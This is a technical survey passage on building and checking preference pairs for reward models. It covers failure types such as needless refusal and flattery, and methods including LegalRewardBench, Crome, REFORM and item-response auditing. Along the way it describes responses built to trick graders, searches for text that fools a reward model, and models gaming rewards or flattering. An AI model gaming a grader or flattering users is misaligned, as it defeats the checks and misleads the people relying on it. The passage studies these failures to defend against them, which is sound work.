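Finally, developers need a rule for responses that fail in two ways. They can discard these responses, give them two labels, or rank the failure types and label each response by its highest-ranked failure. Discarding them gives the cleanest measurements but may throw away much of the data. In the counselling experiment, replies from the model trained without penalties averaged more than four of the listed flaws. Using two labels keeps the data, but an error on such a pair then counts against both types, even if the reward model missed only one of the failures.

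### Why opposite failures belong together

A reward model can get every needless-refusal pair right by always preferring the response that answers. To expose this, the dataset also needs pairs in which the better response declines and the worse one answers without grounds. With a pairs of one kind and b of the other, a reward model that always prefers answers, or always prefers refusals, scores at most

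max(a, b) / (a + b)

which is 50% only if the two counts are equal.

In the legal researchers' tests on ContextualJudgeBench, Skywork-Reward-8B, a specialised reward model, was right on 70% of the pairs with a needless refusal but on only 2% of those with an unwarranted answer. A test set with only needless refusals would have made it look fairly competent.

Padding and omission are also opposites. Always preferring the longer response gets every pair right if the dataset contains only omissions, and always preferring the shorter one does if it contains only padding. On the question-answering part of ContextualJudgeBench, all the general-purpose language models scored at least 78% on pairs where the better response was more concise and at most 40% on pairs where it was more complete, because they were mostly just choosing the shorter response. The opposite of flattery is needless coldness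 or disagreement.

Some opposite failures can share a prompt and a good answer. For example, a good answer about the Suez Canal is better than both a padded version and a version that leaves out the year. Needless refusal and unwarranted answering can't share a prompt, because the right response to a prompt is either to answer or to decline. They need two closely matched prompts, which a developer can make by keeping the question and removing the evidence from one. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests language models in a similar way. The instructions tell a model to answer when the supplied text is sufficient and to reply "I don't know" when it isn't, so a model that always answers or always declines will get some cases wrong.

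### LegalRewardBench

LegalRewardBench, the dataset in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, applies most of these ideas. It has 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each comes with a reference answer and a passage that contains the answer.

Each question appears with six different sets of ten passages. Three sets contain the passage needed to answer it and nine distractors. The other three contain only distractors and leave out everything from the same part of the source book, so the model should decline to answer. The researchers picked distractors at random, by shared words, or by similar meaning. When the distractors were random, the models correctly declined 95% of the time. When the distractors were on similar subjects, they declined only about 74% of the time, so most of the unwarranted answers came from those sets.

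Four language models were given each question under all six conditions and produced 2,400 responses. Their failures are natural because the models were not told to fail. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether each response answered or declined and, if it answered, whether it was faithful, correct and complete. The ordered rule described earlier then determined the preferred response in each pair, and the dimension that decided the pair became its type. The resulting 1,220 pairs are very unevenly distributed across the types.

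| Type of pair | Training | Validation and test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 451 | 159 | 610 |
| Unwarranted answer | 264 | 83 | 347 |
| Faithfulness | 145 | 24 | 169 |
| Correctness | 49 | 7 | 56 |
| Completeness | 31 | 7 | 38 |
| All | 940 | 280 | 1,220 |

A pair's type is the highest-ranked criterion on which the two responses differ, so the worse response in a faithfulness pair may also be wrong and incomplete. Lower-ranked types mix in fewer other failures, since the responses in a completeness pair, for example, tie on everything ranked above completeness. These types are also rarer, because a pair that differs on a higher criterion is assigned to that one instead. The chosen response isn't always good. If two answers are equally unfaithful, the correct one is chosen. The labels are reasonably stable, as replacing the judge with three others reversed only 1.2% of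 the preferences.

The pairs include both kinds of refusal failure, but in unequal numbers. On the original 280 validation and test pairs, a reward model that always preferred an answer to a refusal, and guessed on the rest, would get 159 + 19 = 178 right, or about 64%.

### What training on the legal pairs achieved

The researchers trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities serve as the reward. The loss is the same as for an ordinary reward model, with

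r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is a copy from before training and β is a constant, here 0.1. At test time the researchers used only the log-probability of the response. For the legal pairs they divided it by the number of tokens (words or word fragments).

They trained two language models on ContextualJudgeBench, on the legal pairs, and on both. They also made a length-balanced version of the legal data, because the refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers paired with them about 100. The table gives accuracy on the 280 legal validation and test pairs. The Ministral-8B accuracies are averages over three runs, but the intervals come from one run.

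| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B | 95% interval, Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% | 53.4–64.9 |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4% | 67.6% | 61.1–72.0 |
| Legal | 63.6% | 61.9% | 54.9–66.3 |
| Both | 65.7% | 66.0% | 59.6–70.7 |
| Legal, length-balanced | 81.1% | 81.8% | 76.8–85.9 |
| Both, legal part length-balanced | 81.4% | 84.9% | 80.4–88.7 |

The original legal pairs helped little, and 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench with no legal focus helped slightly more. Length-balancing appears to have made a large difference, and the researchers conclude that how the pairs are constructed matters more than how many there are.

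That is probably true, but the rewriting also changed one of the failure types. Ministral-8B lengthened the correct refusals by explaining what was missing, but for the needless refusals it was instructed to ignore the passages and answer confidently from general knowledge. The needless refusals therefore became answers with no basis in the supplied text. As a result, only the ContextualJudgeBench pairs still penalise a reward model that always prefers refusals. The legal pairs no longer do, because none of their rejected responses is a short refusal any more.

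The researchers also rewrote the test pairs. Models trained on the original legal data therefore learned from needless refusals but were tested on invented answers, while models trained on the rewritten data saw the same kind of failure, from the same writer, in both training and testing. On the 156 test pairs alone, Ministral-8B rose from 56.4% to 91.7%. By subtraction, it rose only from about 63% to 77% on the 124 validation pairs. This gap might exist because the validation pairs were not rewritten, since the researchers' record of computing time lists rewriting only for the training and test pairs. If so, 14 points is a better estimate of the benefit than 35.

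Contrast between the responses seems to matter. When the researchers trained on the chosen responses alone, with the same data and settings, test accuracy rose by only 1.9 points.

### Weak results on completeness

Only seven of the 280 legal pairs test completeness, so the useful evidence comes from ContextualJudgeBench, whose 373 test pairs cover the failure types more evenly. These are the results for Ministral-8B before training and after training on both datasets, with the legal data balanced for length.

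| Type of pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 74.4% | 93.0% |
| Unwarranted answer | 30.0% | 78.0% |
| Faithfulness, questions | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| Completeness, questions | 28.0% | 50.0% |
| Completeness, summaries | 38.3% | 44.7% |
| Conciseness, questions | 82.0% | 96.0% |
| Conciseness, summaries | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| All | 56.8% | 72.7% |

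The model learned to tell when to decline without becoming more prone to needless refusals. It did no better than guessing on completeness. The researchers read 40 of its remaining errors and found that 55% were completeness failures.

They blame an imbalance of 25 to 1 between refusal and completeness pairs in the combined training data. That ratio matches the legal pairs alone, which include 957 refusal pairs and 38 completeness pairs. The combined data also includes the 1,600 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench, where completeness is one of four main dimensions, so the overall imbalance must be much smaller.

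The scoring method is at least as likely a cause. On ContextualJudgeBench, the researchers summed the token log-probabilities without dividing by length. Each token's log-probability is at most zero, so extra text can only lower the total. If every token contributed −1, a 50-token answer would score −50 and a more complete 90-token answer −90. The high accuracy on conciseness fits this explanation. An ordinary reward model with a separate scoring layer would not penalize length in this way.

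### Transfer to American law

The researchers also tested their models on two sets of questions about US law. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer and came with the relevant statute or case.

| Model | Housing law before | After | Bar exam before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 54.2% | 70.4% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.8% | 55.4% | 54.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 60.7% | 61.5% |

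Ministral-8B improved a lot on the 500 housing questions. Before training, it preferred "Yes" almost regardless of the statute, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose answer was "Yes" and 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2%, respectively. A test set containing only questions whose answer was "Yes" would have shown only the drop from 100% to 60.7%.

The other gains are within the margin of error. The bar exam set has 117 questions, and Ministral-8B's 95% intervals on it run from 47% to 65% before training and from 52% to 69% after. One clear gain out of six is weak evidence that the skill transfers in general, though it shows that transfer is possible.

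### How many pairs each type should get

In evaluation, the number of pairs for each failure type determines how precisely accuracy on that type can be measured. If a reward model gets five of seven completeness pairs right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 36% to 92%, which is too wide to be of much use. Around 100 pairs give a margin of about plus or minus ten percentage points, and around 400 reduce it to about five.

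Those figures assume independent pairs. The legal researchers split their data by question, using 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing, so the 280 evaluation pairs come from about 20 questions. A model that misunderstands one question may get a dozen pairs wrong. If results on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the 280 pairs would provide about as much information as 78 independent ones, and the published intervals would be too narrow by a factor of almost two. Each failure type therefore needs enough different prompts as well as enough pairs.

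A common failure type dominates early in training. When all margins are zero, each pair pulls on the scores with a strength of 0.5, so the 715 refusal pairs in the legal training data exert 23 times the total pull of the 31 completeness pairs. The imbalance shrinks as the reward model learns. Once the refusal margins reach 4, their total pull falls to about 13, which is less than the 15.5 from the completeness pairs if their margins are still zero. The reward model can therefore still learn a rare type later, unless training stops first or the common pairs have already taught it a shortcut that works against the rare type.

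The simplest plan is to start with the same number of pairs for each failure type. Pair groups provide equal numbers automatically, although refusals and unwarranted answers still need their matched prompts. If the overall accuracy should reflect how often each failure occurs in practice, the developer can weight the accuracy for each type afterwards.

It is hard to get equal numbers of each type of pair from natural failures. The legal researchers suggest showing the rare pairs to the model more often, but repeating 31 pairs 23 times would encourage the model to memorise them. Collecting more responses adds rare pairs only slowly. When the researchers doubled the number of retrieval conditions to twelve, and the responses to 4,800, they got 113 completeness pairs and 2,007 refusal pairs. At that rate, 400 completeness pairs would take about 17,000 responses. Planting rare failures on purpose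 is likely to take much less work.

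## Producing the rejected responses

After defining the failure types, developers need responses that fail in those ways. They can rewrite a good response to make it worse in one way, tell a language model to answer badly, collect mistakes that models make without being told to, or search for bad responses that the current reward model overrates. Methods that give more control over the failure tend to produce responses that look less like mistakes a model would make by itself.

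### Rewriting a good response

Rewriting starts from a prompt, a good response and one attribute to make worse. It should produce a near copy of the response with only the intended flaw. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes an elaborate version called Crome, which starts from the roughly 60,000 preference pairs of UltraFeedback and uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, for most of the process.

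Given a prompt and its two responses, Gemini first generates five attributes that matter for answering the prompt, with weights that add up to 1. For a user's request for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, it listed accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10). It then lists five concrete things that raise or lower each attribute, such as an explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat.

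Gemini then degrades the chosen response and improves the rejected response, one attribute at a time, under instructions to leave everything else unchanged. Each original pair yields ten new pairs. In five of them, the chosen response is preferred to a degraded version of itself, so those five make up a pair group. In the other five, an improved version of the rejected response is preferred to the original version.

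A language model is then prompted to compare each rewrite with its original. The rewrite passes only if the intended attribute has clearly changed and nothing else has. If every step takes one call to a language model, the process takes about 26 calls per original pair, or about 1.6 million for the whole dataset. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the cost could be a problem at larger scales.

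Finally, a filter removes pairs that would contribute little to the reward model's training. A reward model trained only on the original data estimates the probability that the better response is preferred, and the filter keeps a pair only if that probability is below 0.8, which means the pull on the scores in the earlier tables must exceed 0.2. In the Suez Canal group, the filter would keep the flattering answer (0.40) and the padded one (0.57), and drop the refusal (0.05) and the wrong date (0.18). This saves training time but breaks up the pair groups, and a failure type that the reward model already handles could almost disappear from the data. A developer who wants equal numbers of each type, or a test set, should skip this step.

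### What else the rewrites changed

The global warming example shows how hard it is to change one attribute alone. The good answer is a table with one row for greenhouse gas emissions and one for land use changes. It explains how each warms the planet and ends by noting that there are other causes. Here are three of the degraded versions.

| Attribute to make worse | Intended change | Unwanted side change |
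|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Greenhouse gases now warm the planet by making the sky brighter, and cleared land does so by becoming smoother | The closing note calls the two causes "really the same thing", which contradicts the table and confuses the reader |
| Clarity | The explanations of how each cause leads to warming are gone | The answer has lost content, so it is also less complete, and it is 35 words shorter |
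| Format | The table has become plain text | The user asked for a table, so the answer now ignores an instruction |

All three passed the check. The problem with the clarity rewrite probably began with the list of attributes. The prompt requires attributes that don't overlap, but Gemini listed explanations and specific examples under both completeness and clarity, so deleting them lowers both. The check relies on the same list, so it was unlikely to catch the problem. A reward model trained on this pair might learn something about clarity, or only that shorter answers are worse. Its accuracy on "clarity" pairs would partly measure completeness.

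Srivastava and colleagues also prove that if each rewrite flips exactly one real attribute and leaves every shortcut cue unchanged, the error in the learned weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of cues, so even thousands of them would do little harm. The Mont Blanc rewrite leaves the cues unchanged, but the clarity rewrite doesn't, and the researchers acknowledge that real rewrites change other features too.

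The method suits code better than prose because developers can run tests on code, while no such test exists for clarity. The public dataset Code-Preference-Pairs matches working programs with copies that contain inserted bugs. Tests on the altered copy can confirm that the bug breaks something and show whether the rest still works.

### Ties from unrelated prompts

Some side changes are unavoidable, since an answer that leaves something out is nearly always shorter. To counter this, Crome adds pairs of responses labelled as equally good. It makes each pair by taking two responses to one prompt and attaching both to an unrelated prompt. For example, the good Suez answer and its padded version might be attached to "How do I descale a kettle?" Neither answers that question, so the reward model should give them the same score. If it scores the longer one higher, training on the tie reduces the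 gap.

For a tie-labelled pair with margin d, the loss is

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ]

which is lowest at d = 0, where it equals about 0.69. The pull towards zero is σ(|d|) − ½. It is 0.38 at a margin of 2 and never exceeds 0.5. The full training loss is

total loss = sum of −log σ(margin) over original and rewritten pairs + λ × sum of tie losses

and Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1. (Their printed formula has one minus sign too many, which would push tied scores apart, but their explanation makes the intention clear.) The filter applies here too. A tie-labelled pair stays only if the first reward model gives one response a probability above 0.7, which means a margin of more than about 0.85 in either direction. Every tie that survives therefore corrects an existing preference.

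A reward model can satisfy all of these ties by ignoring length only when the answer is off topic, and still reward length as before when the answer is relevant. The researchers' own example has the same limitation: they describe a reward model that has wrongly learned to favour bullet points, and say that the ties teach it to reward bullet points only in relevant answers. Most answers that a reward model has to score are at least roughly relevant, so the ties can leave these biases in place for most of them.

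They also tried ties under the original prompt. Gemini kept the rejected response's style but rewrote its content to match the chosen response, and they labeled the pair a tie. This directly addresses style in relevant answers, but it depends on an accurate rewrite, and the content often matched imperfectly. A simpler variant tied a response to its own paraphrase. Every kind of tie improved on rewriting alone. Ties from unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench, a common set of test pairs for reward models, while the content-matched ties did best on reWordBench, which changes the RewardBench pairs by, for example, paraphrasing them or adding typos or irrelevant text.

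### Crome against RRM

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, a 2024 method that reuses responses from other prompts without rewriting them. For example, a good answer about boiling eggs becomes the rejected response to the question about the Suez Canal. RRM also uses pairs in which neither response belongs to the prompt. Such data is easy to produce, but the only failure it adds is answering the wrong question.

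The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for ordinary reward models, which score each response separately. The first three columns of figures are for reward models built on Gemma 2-9B. The last three give Crome's lead over RRM, in percentage points, for that base model and two others, calculated before rounding.

| Category | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome | Lead, Gemma 2-9B | Lead, Qwen2.5-7B | Lead, Gemma 2-2B |
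|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| Chat-Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% | −3.3 | −1.0 | +4.3 |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% | +10.9 | +6.5 | +9.9 |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% | +1.4 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% | +2.0 | +2.6 | +5.5 |

Crome is clearly better on safety and reasoning, but it scores below RRM on Chat-Hard with both larger models. The 3.3-point gap with Gemma 2-9B is probably not due to chance, because the standard deviation of accuracy across three training runs was less than a point. The researchers repeated the comparison with reward models that read both responses together and pick one. Across all six comparisons, Crome trailed RRM three times on Chat-Hard and five times on Chat. RRM's mismatched answers may prepare a reward model well for Chat-Hard, where many rejected responses look polished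 but don't do what the prompt asked. If so, a set of failure types needs off-topic answers as well as damaged versions of good ones.

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the rewritten data did not improve accuracy. Crome got 74.0% right, against 74.6% for the reward model trained on the original pairs alone. On reWordBench, Crome got 69.8% right, against 65.7% for RRM and 61.5% for the model trained on the original pairs. The gains appear only on test pairs that differ from the training data, so a developer who checked only held-out pairs from the same source would have concluded that the rewriting didn't help.

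The choice of rewriter matters somewhat. For reward models that read both responses together, replacing Gemini with the smaller, openly available Gemma 3-27B lowered the RewardBench average from 87.8% to 85.2%, which was still above RRM's 82.5%.

The researchers also tested the reward models in best-of-N selection on WildGuardTest, which includes harmful requests that try to trick a model into complying. With 32 responses to choose from, harmful requests succeeded 39.4% of the time under Crome, 41.7% under RRM and 42.1% under the reward model trained on the original pairs, a modest improvement for Crome. More worryingly, the success rate was only about 32% under all three reward models with two responses to choose from, so a wider choice made the system less safe in every case.

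### Telling a model to answer badly

A developer can also instruct a language model to answer the prompt badly in a specific respect, without starting from a good response. In RMBoost, an early related method from 2024, a language model writes one response and then, with that response in its context, writes a second that it has been instructed to make better or worse in respects such as helpfulness or completeness. The instruction determines the label, so nobody has to judge the pair.

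Instructing a model to write the rejected response from scratch suits failures that change the whole answer. A needless refusal to answer a question about the Suez Canal, for example, can't be made by lightly editing a good answer, because none of the answer would remain. But a response written from scratch differs from the chosen one in length, wording and structure as well as in the intended failure. A model told to make a subtle mistake may also make an obvious one, or answer correctly, and then the label is wrong.

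Deliberately constructed failures can be very useful in testing, even if they look artificial. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a grader for answers to questions about images, using a language model that checks each answer against a list of criteria. If a criterion has an exact answer, the model only extracts the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the reference. To test the grader, they used language models to construct 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four types. A false positive means the grader gave a response credit it hadn't earned.

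| Test responses | Program compares values | Language model judges alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses, accuracy | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| No final answer, false positives | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant answer, false positives | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible answer, false positives | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Attempt to trick the grader, false positives | 18.0% | 21.2% |

The program seems to contribute nothing on ordinary responses. The differences on the constructed failures are modest, but all four are in the same direction. Yu and colleagues argue that these differences matter because a model in training will find and repeat whatever earns undeserved credit.

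Responses with no final answer caused about twice as many false positives as responses with plausible wrong answers. Their reasoning can include the right answer several times without concluding that it is correct. A developer who considered only factual errors would not have tested for missing final answers.

### Collecting natural failures

Language models make plenty of mistakes without being told to. To collect them, a developer needs prompts with trusted responses, models to answer the same prompts, and a way to tell which answers are wrong. Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026), in *TOUMAII*, did this for tool calls, the structured requests through which a language model uses other software, such as a weather service. They started from Toucan, a dataset of about 1.5 million conversations that contain tool calls. They gave each conversation up to the point of a call, along with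 the list of available tools, to six small language models and compared the models' calls with the recorded ones.

This produced 9.65 million candidate pairs, and 46.8% of them passed the filters. The largest group removed, about 2.8 million, had calls that matched the recorded one. The filters removed another 1.65 million because the recorded call contained a passage of more than 30 words, and the comparison couldn't reliably tell a wrong passage from a correct one worded differently. They also removed about 81,000 calls that appeared later in the same conversation as correct ones, since the small model had only made the right call early. Most of the other removed pairs were duplicates. Some pairs fell under more than one rule.

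A program then sorted the failures by type. The smallest model, with 350 million parameters, mostly failed by making no tool call, which accounted for up to 75% of its rejected responses. The larger models more often called the right tool with a wrong value, which accounted for up to 50% of theirs. Choosing a model is therefore a crude way to choose a failure type, since better models make subtler mistakes, though they also make fewer.

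The main weakness is that a call can differ from the recorded one and still be right. For one request for the price of Bitcoin, the recorded call gives the currency as "usd" and the rejected one as "USD". The rejected call fails only if the software is case-sensitive. Pötzsch and colleagues did not run the calls, and they acknowledge that some rejected ones may be valid.

A chosen call can also be wrong, because the researchers selected whole conversations that went well, and these can include failed calls. In one conversation, the weather service doesn't recognise "Lisbon", and the recorded assistant succeeds only on a later attempt with "Lisboa".

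Instead of training a reward model, they tested the data by training a 3-billion-parameter language model with DPO and direct imitation of the chosen responses. Averaged over four training runs, its overall score on a tool-use benchmark fell from 37.8% to 37.0%, while training on a rival dataset gave 36.0%. Accuracy on tests built from real users' requests rose by about a point, but accuracy at noticing that none of the available tools fitted the request fell from 76.0% to 67.5%. Every chosen response in the data is a tool call, so no training pair penalises a needless one. Data that rejects needless refusals but never unwarranted answers has the same problem.

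For open questions, no program can do the comparison, so experts have to judge the answers. Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026), in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, built a dataset for training language models to follow Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts put questions to three language models at a time and marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable. They kept only the questions that drew at least one unacceptable answer. The team then paired the unacceptable answers to each question with a good one, which an expert had usually written or revised.

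The result closely resembles a set of pair groups. It has 5,386 pairs from 2,243 prompts. Almost all the prompts (95.8%) have exactly one accepted answer, and most have two or three rejected ones. But the experts recorded only that an answer was unacceptable, not how it failed, so measuring accuracy by failure type would require labeling more than 5,000 rejected answers. Experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of the pairs and models wrote the rejected ones, so a reward model could use authorship as a shortcut.

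There is little evidence that the pairs help. Sencar and colleagues trained one language model on the experts' answers alone and another on both the answers and the pairs, again with DPO. In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, three of the experts preferred the model trained with the pairs in 28.0% of judgements and the other in 20.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). Their agreement on this comparison was barely above chance (kappa = 0.04). The comparison was also a weak test of the new pairs, because they made up less than 3% of the preference pairs used in training.

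### Searching for responses that fool the reward model

The methods described so far take little or no account of what the reward model already gets wrong. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to guide the writing of new bad responses. Its method, REFORM, needs a preference dataset, a reward model trained on it, and a second language model trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so that it tends to write the kind of response that people rejected.

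REFORM writes a bad response one token at a time. At each step, the badly trained model proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the method picks the one that maximises

r(x, text so far + token) + α log π⁻(token | x, text so far)

where r is the reward model's score, π⁻ is the badly trained model and α is a constant. The first term favours text that the reward model overrates. The second keeps the text fluent. The finished response goes into the new training data only if it scores higher than the chosen response. Of the four bad Suez answers, only the padded one would qualify, with 2.3 against 2.0.

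The search is slow because the reward model scores every candidate token. With ten candidates per step, a 200-token response requires 2,000 scores. The scores are also somewhat unreliable, since the reward model was trained on complete responses and is used here on partial ones.

To limit computation, Pathmanathan and Huang searched on only the 5% of training pairs with the largest margins, which earlier work had found to influence training most. They also ran the search in reverse, looking for good responses with low scores. Together, the two searches added about 10% to the dataset, whereas RRM's version of the same data was eight times the original size.

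After retraining on the enlarged dataset, the reward model generally performed better with padding, repetition and misspelt harmful words, but slightly worse with capital letters. On ordinary pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these falls could easily be due to chance.

The case for using the search to produce rejected responses is weaker than these results suggest. Random changes to the text and prompts asking a language model to vary named attributes were about as good at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated. The search was clearly better only at finding good responses that the reward model underrated. Someone still has to label the failures afterwards, because the badly trained model can fail in any way.

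A high score also doesn't prove that a response is bad. The badly trained model might write a decent answer that deserves its score, and marking that answer as rejected would teach the reward model a new mistake. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assess whether the responses found in their tests were really bad. They recommend a further round of human judgement in practice, but they used the search results in training without one. The failures are also specific to one version of one reward model, and retraining may only shift the problem to other flaws, as it did in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment.

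### Control and realism

Rewriting an answer so that only the date changes is a very good way to test whether a reward model can detect a wrong date, but a rather poor guide to how often the model will miss the errors of real systems. In an ablation in RewardBench 2, a later set of reward model tests, reward models had more trouble with natural factual errors than with those a language model had been instructed to make.

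This is probably because a model told to make a mistake writes something it would otherwise avoid, and another model can detect the mistake for the same reason. A natural error is one the model was likely enough to write without being told to, and a reward model built on a similar language model may well make the same error.

Test accuracy on instructed errors therefore probably overstates a reward model's ability. Natural failures should make up the test wherever there are enough of them. For rare types, such as completeness in LegalRewardBench, planted failures are better than nothing, provided their results appear separately. But some natural failures may be hard only because the label is wrong. A reward model that gives "USD" and "usd" the same score loses credit on that pair, although equal scores may be correct. Natural test pairs therefore need more checking than planted ones.

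The ablation is much weaker evidence about training data. A reward model still learns from an easy pair until the pair's margin has grown, and Crome's gains on safety and reasoning came from rewritten responses. It seems sensible to use rewriting to get enough pairs of every type, then add natural failures for the types where they are common. This is a guess, since no experiment described here compares that mixture with either kind of pair alone.

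Whatever the mixture, training and test failures should come from different sources. If one language model produces both with the same prompt, the reward model can do well on the test by recognising patterns typical of that model's writing. This may be part of why the legal models improved much more on the rewritten test pairs than on the validation pairs. A developer who trains on Gemini's rewrites could test on natural mistakes from several other models to get a better idea of whether the reward model has learned to recognise wrong dates in general or only the kinds of date errors Gemini produces.

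## Checking labels and removing cues that give the answer away

When a developer deliberately adds a failure to a response, the pair gets its label before anyone has read it. Someone therefore has to check that the chosen response is sound and that the rejected one has the intended failure and no other. Even when the labels are correct, an irrelevant feature may predict them, so developers also have to search the data for these shortcut cues.

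### Checking both responses

An error in the chosen response does the most damage because every pair in the group uses that response. If the good Suez answer gave 1859, the year digging began, the "wrong date" pair would compare two false answers, and the refusal might be the better response in its pair because it misleads nobody. The flattering and padded copies repeat the false date, so their labels would still be correct, but all four pairs would train the reward model to score a false sentence higher.

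Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked both responses in every pair of *Personalized RewardBench*. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a list of points the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash used this list to write the chosen response and was instructed to avoid its points in the rejected one. Five annotators then scored all 5,660 responses from 1 to 5. The table gives the range of average scores across three subject areas.

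| Quality | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Covers what the user wanted | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The chosen responses are sound, and the rejected ones clearly have the intended failure. The rejected responses are also slightly worse in every other respect, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, so the intended failure is the main difference within a pair but not the only one. When annotators criticised a response, the team regenerated it with the criticism in the prompt. They did this for 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. Repairing these pairs instead of deleting them keeps the difficult prompts in the dataset.

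The annotators divided the pairs among themselves, so their scores can't show how often two people would have agreed.

### Getting a second opinion

Agreement between judges is strong evidence for a label if their mistakes are independent. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time. Both are right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%, so when they agree, the label is correct with probability 81/82, or about 99%. But if they make the same mistakes, they always agree and the label is still correct only 90% of the time.

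Language models share some mistakes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that three commercial language models preferred the more sycophantic of two answers about 75–85% of the time, while people preferred it only about half the time. A panel of such models could therefore agree on the wrong label for most flattery pairs. Using judges from different developers helps a little, but for flattery at least one judge should probably be human.

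Human checkers should see both responses in random order, choose one without knowing the label, and then name what is wrong with the other. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a good reason not to show them the label and ask whether it looks right. In that study, 50 people chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choices. On 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as their choice. They noticed the swap only 9% of the time, though it was harder to spot because the page did not show the other response.

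Language models can also accept false claims about their own choices. Wu had fifteen models choose a response and then told them, calmly, that they had chosen the other. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of trials. When models were explicitly pressured to abandon a choice they had made, the median model did so 91% of the time. If a prompt mentions the expected answer, a model is therefore likely to agree with it whether or not the label is correct.

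People can usually check only a sample of the pairs. If they find 4 bad labels among 200, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 5%. Finding none among 100 is compatible with an error rate of around 3%. The sample should cover each failure type separately, because a rewriter that changes dates reliably may be bad at writing plausible omissions.

### What to do with disputed pairs

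The easiest way to handle disagreement is to delete every pair whose label a judge disputes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this with their training data in *RIGHTDIFF*. A large language model writes its reasoning and a verdict for each pair, and they keep the pair only if the verdict matches the original label. This makes some sense for their purpose, since they use the reasoning to train another model and don't want arguments for the wrong answer.

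For a test set, the same filter can be very misleading. Suppose the set has 100 correctly labelled flattery pairs, and the judge wrongly prefers the flattering response in 30 of them. Deleting the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label leaves 70. A reward model that makes the same mistakes as the judge would have scored 70% on the original set, but now scores 100% because the filter removed every pair it gets wrong.

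Removing the pairs that the judge disputes also changes the mix of failures. If the judge disputes 2% of the wrong-date pairs and 30% of the flattery pairs, 500 of each become 490 and 350. The remaining flattery pairs are also the more blatant ones, so the dataset loses more than 30% of its subtle flattery pairs.

A better procedure is to send disputed pairs to a person who hasn't seen either verdict, and to delete a pair only if that person finds the label wrong or can't decide which response is better. The developer should record how many pairs of each type this removes. Pairs in which neither response is clearly better are a bigger problem in testing than in training, where some of the noise averages out.

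### Finding wrong labels with item response theory

Reading every pair is impractical for a large benchmark, but the pattern of models' answers can show which pairs to check. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Their method comes from educational testing. If weak students get a question right and strong students get it wrong, the answer key may be wrong.

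The probability that a model agrees with the benchmark's label is

P(agree) = c + (d − c) σ( a(θ − b) )

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates weak from strong models. The floor c is the probability of agreement for a very weak model, and the ceiling d is the probability for a very strong one. A hard question with a correct label has a high b and a d near 1, because strong enough models eventually get it right. A wrong label tends to produce a low d.

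Land and Bikel first estimated each model's ability from questions on which stronger models generally did better. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted every question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. Their indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how well the curve fits the answers. A positive value means that the answers fit better if stronger models agree less with the label. They didn't rely on a single estimate of d because it could go wrong. One mislabelled RewardBench 2 question got an estimate of 0.73, which looks fairly healthy, although stronger models agreed with its label less often.

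The indicator was positive for 874 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels. Ranking questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label reached 91.5%, so a developer could get most of the benefit without fitting any curves.

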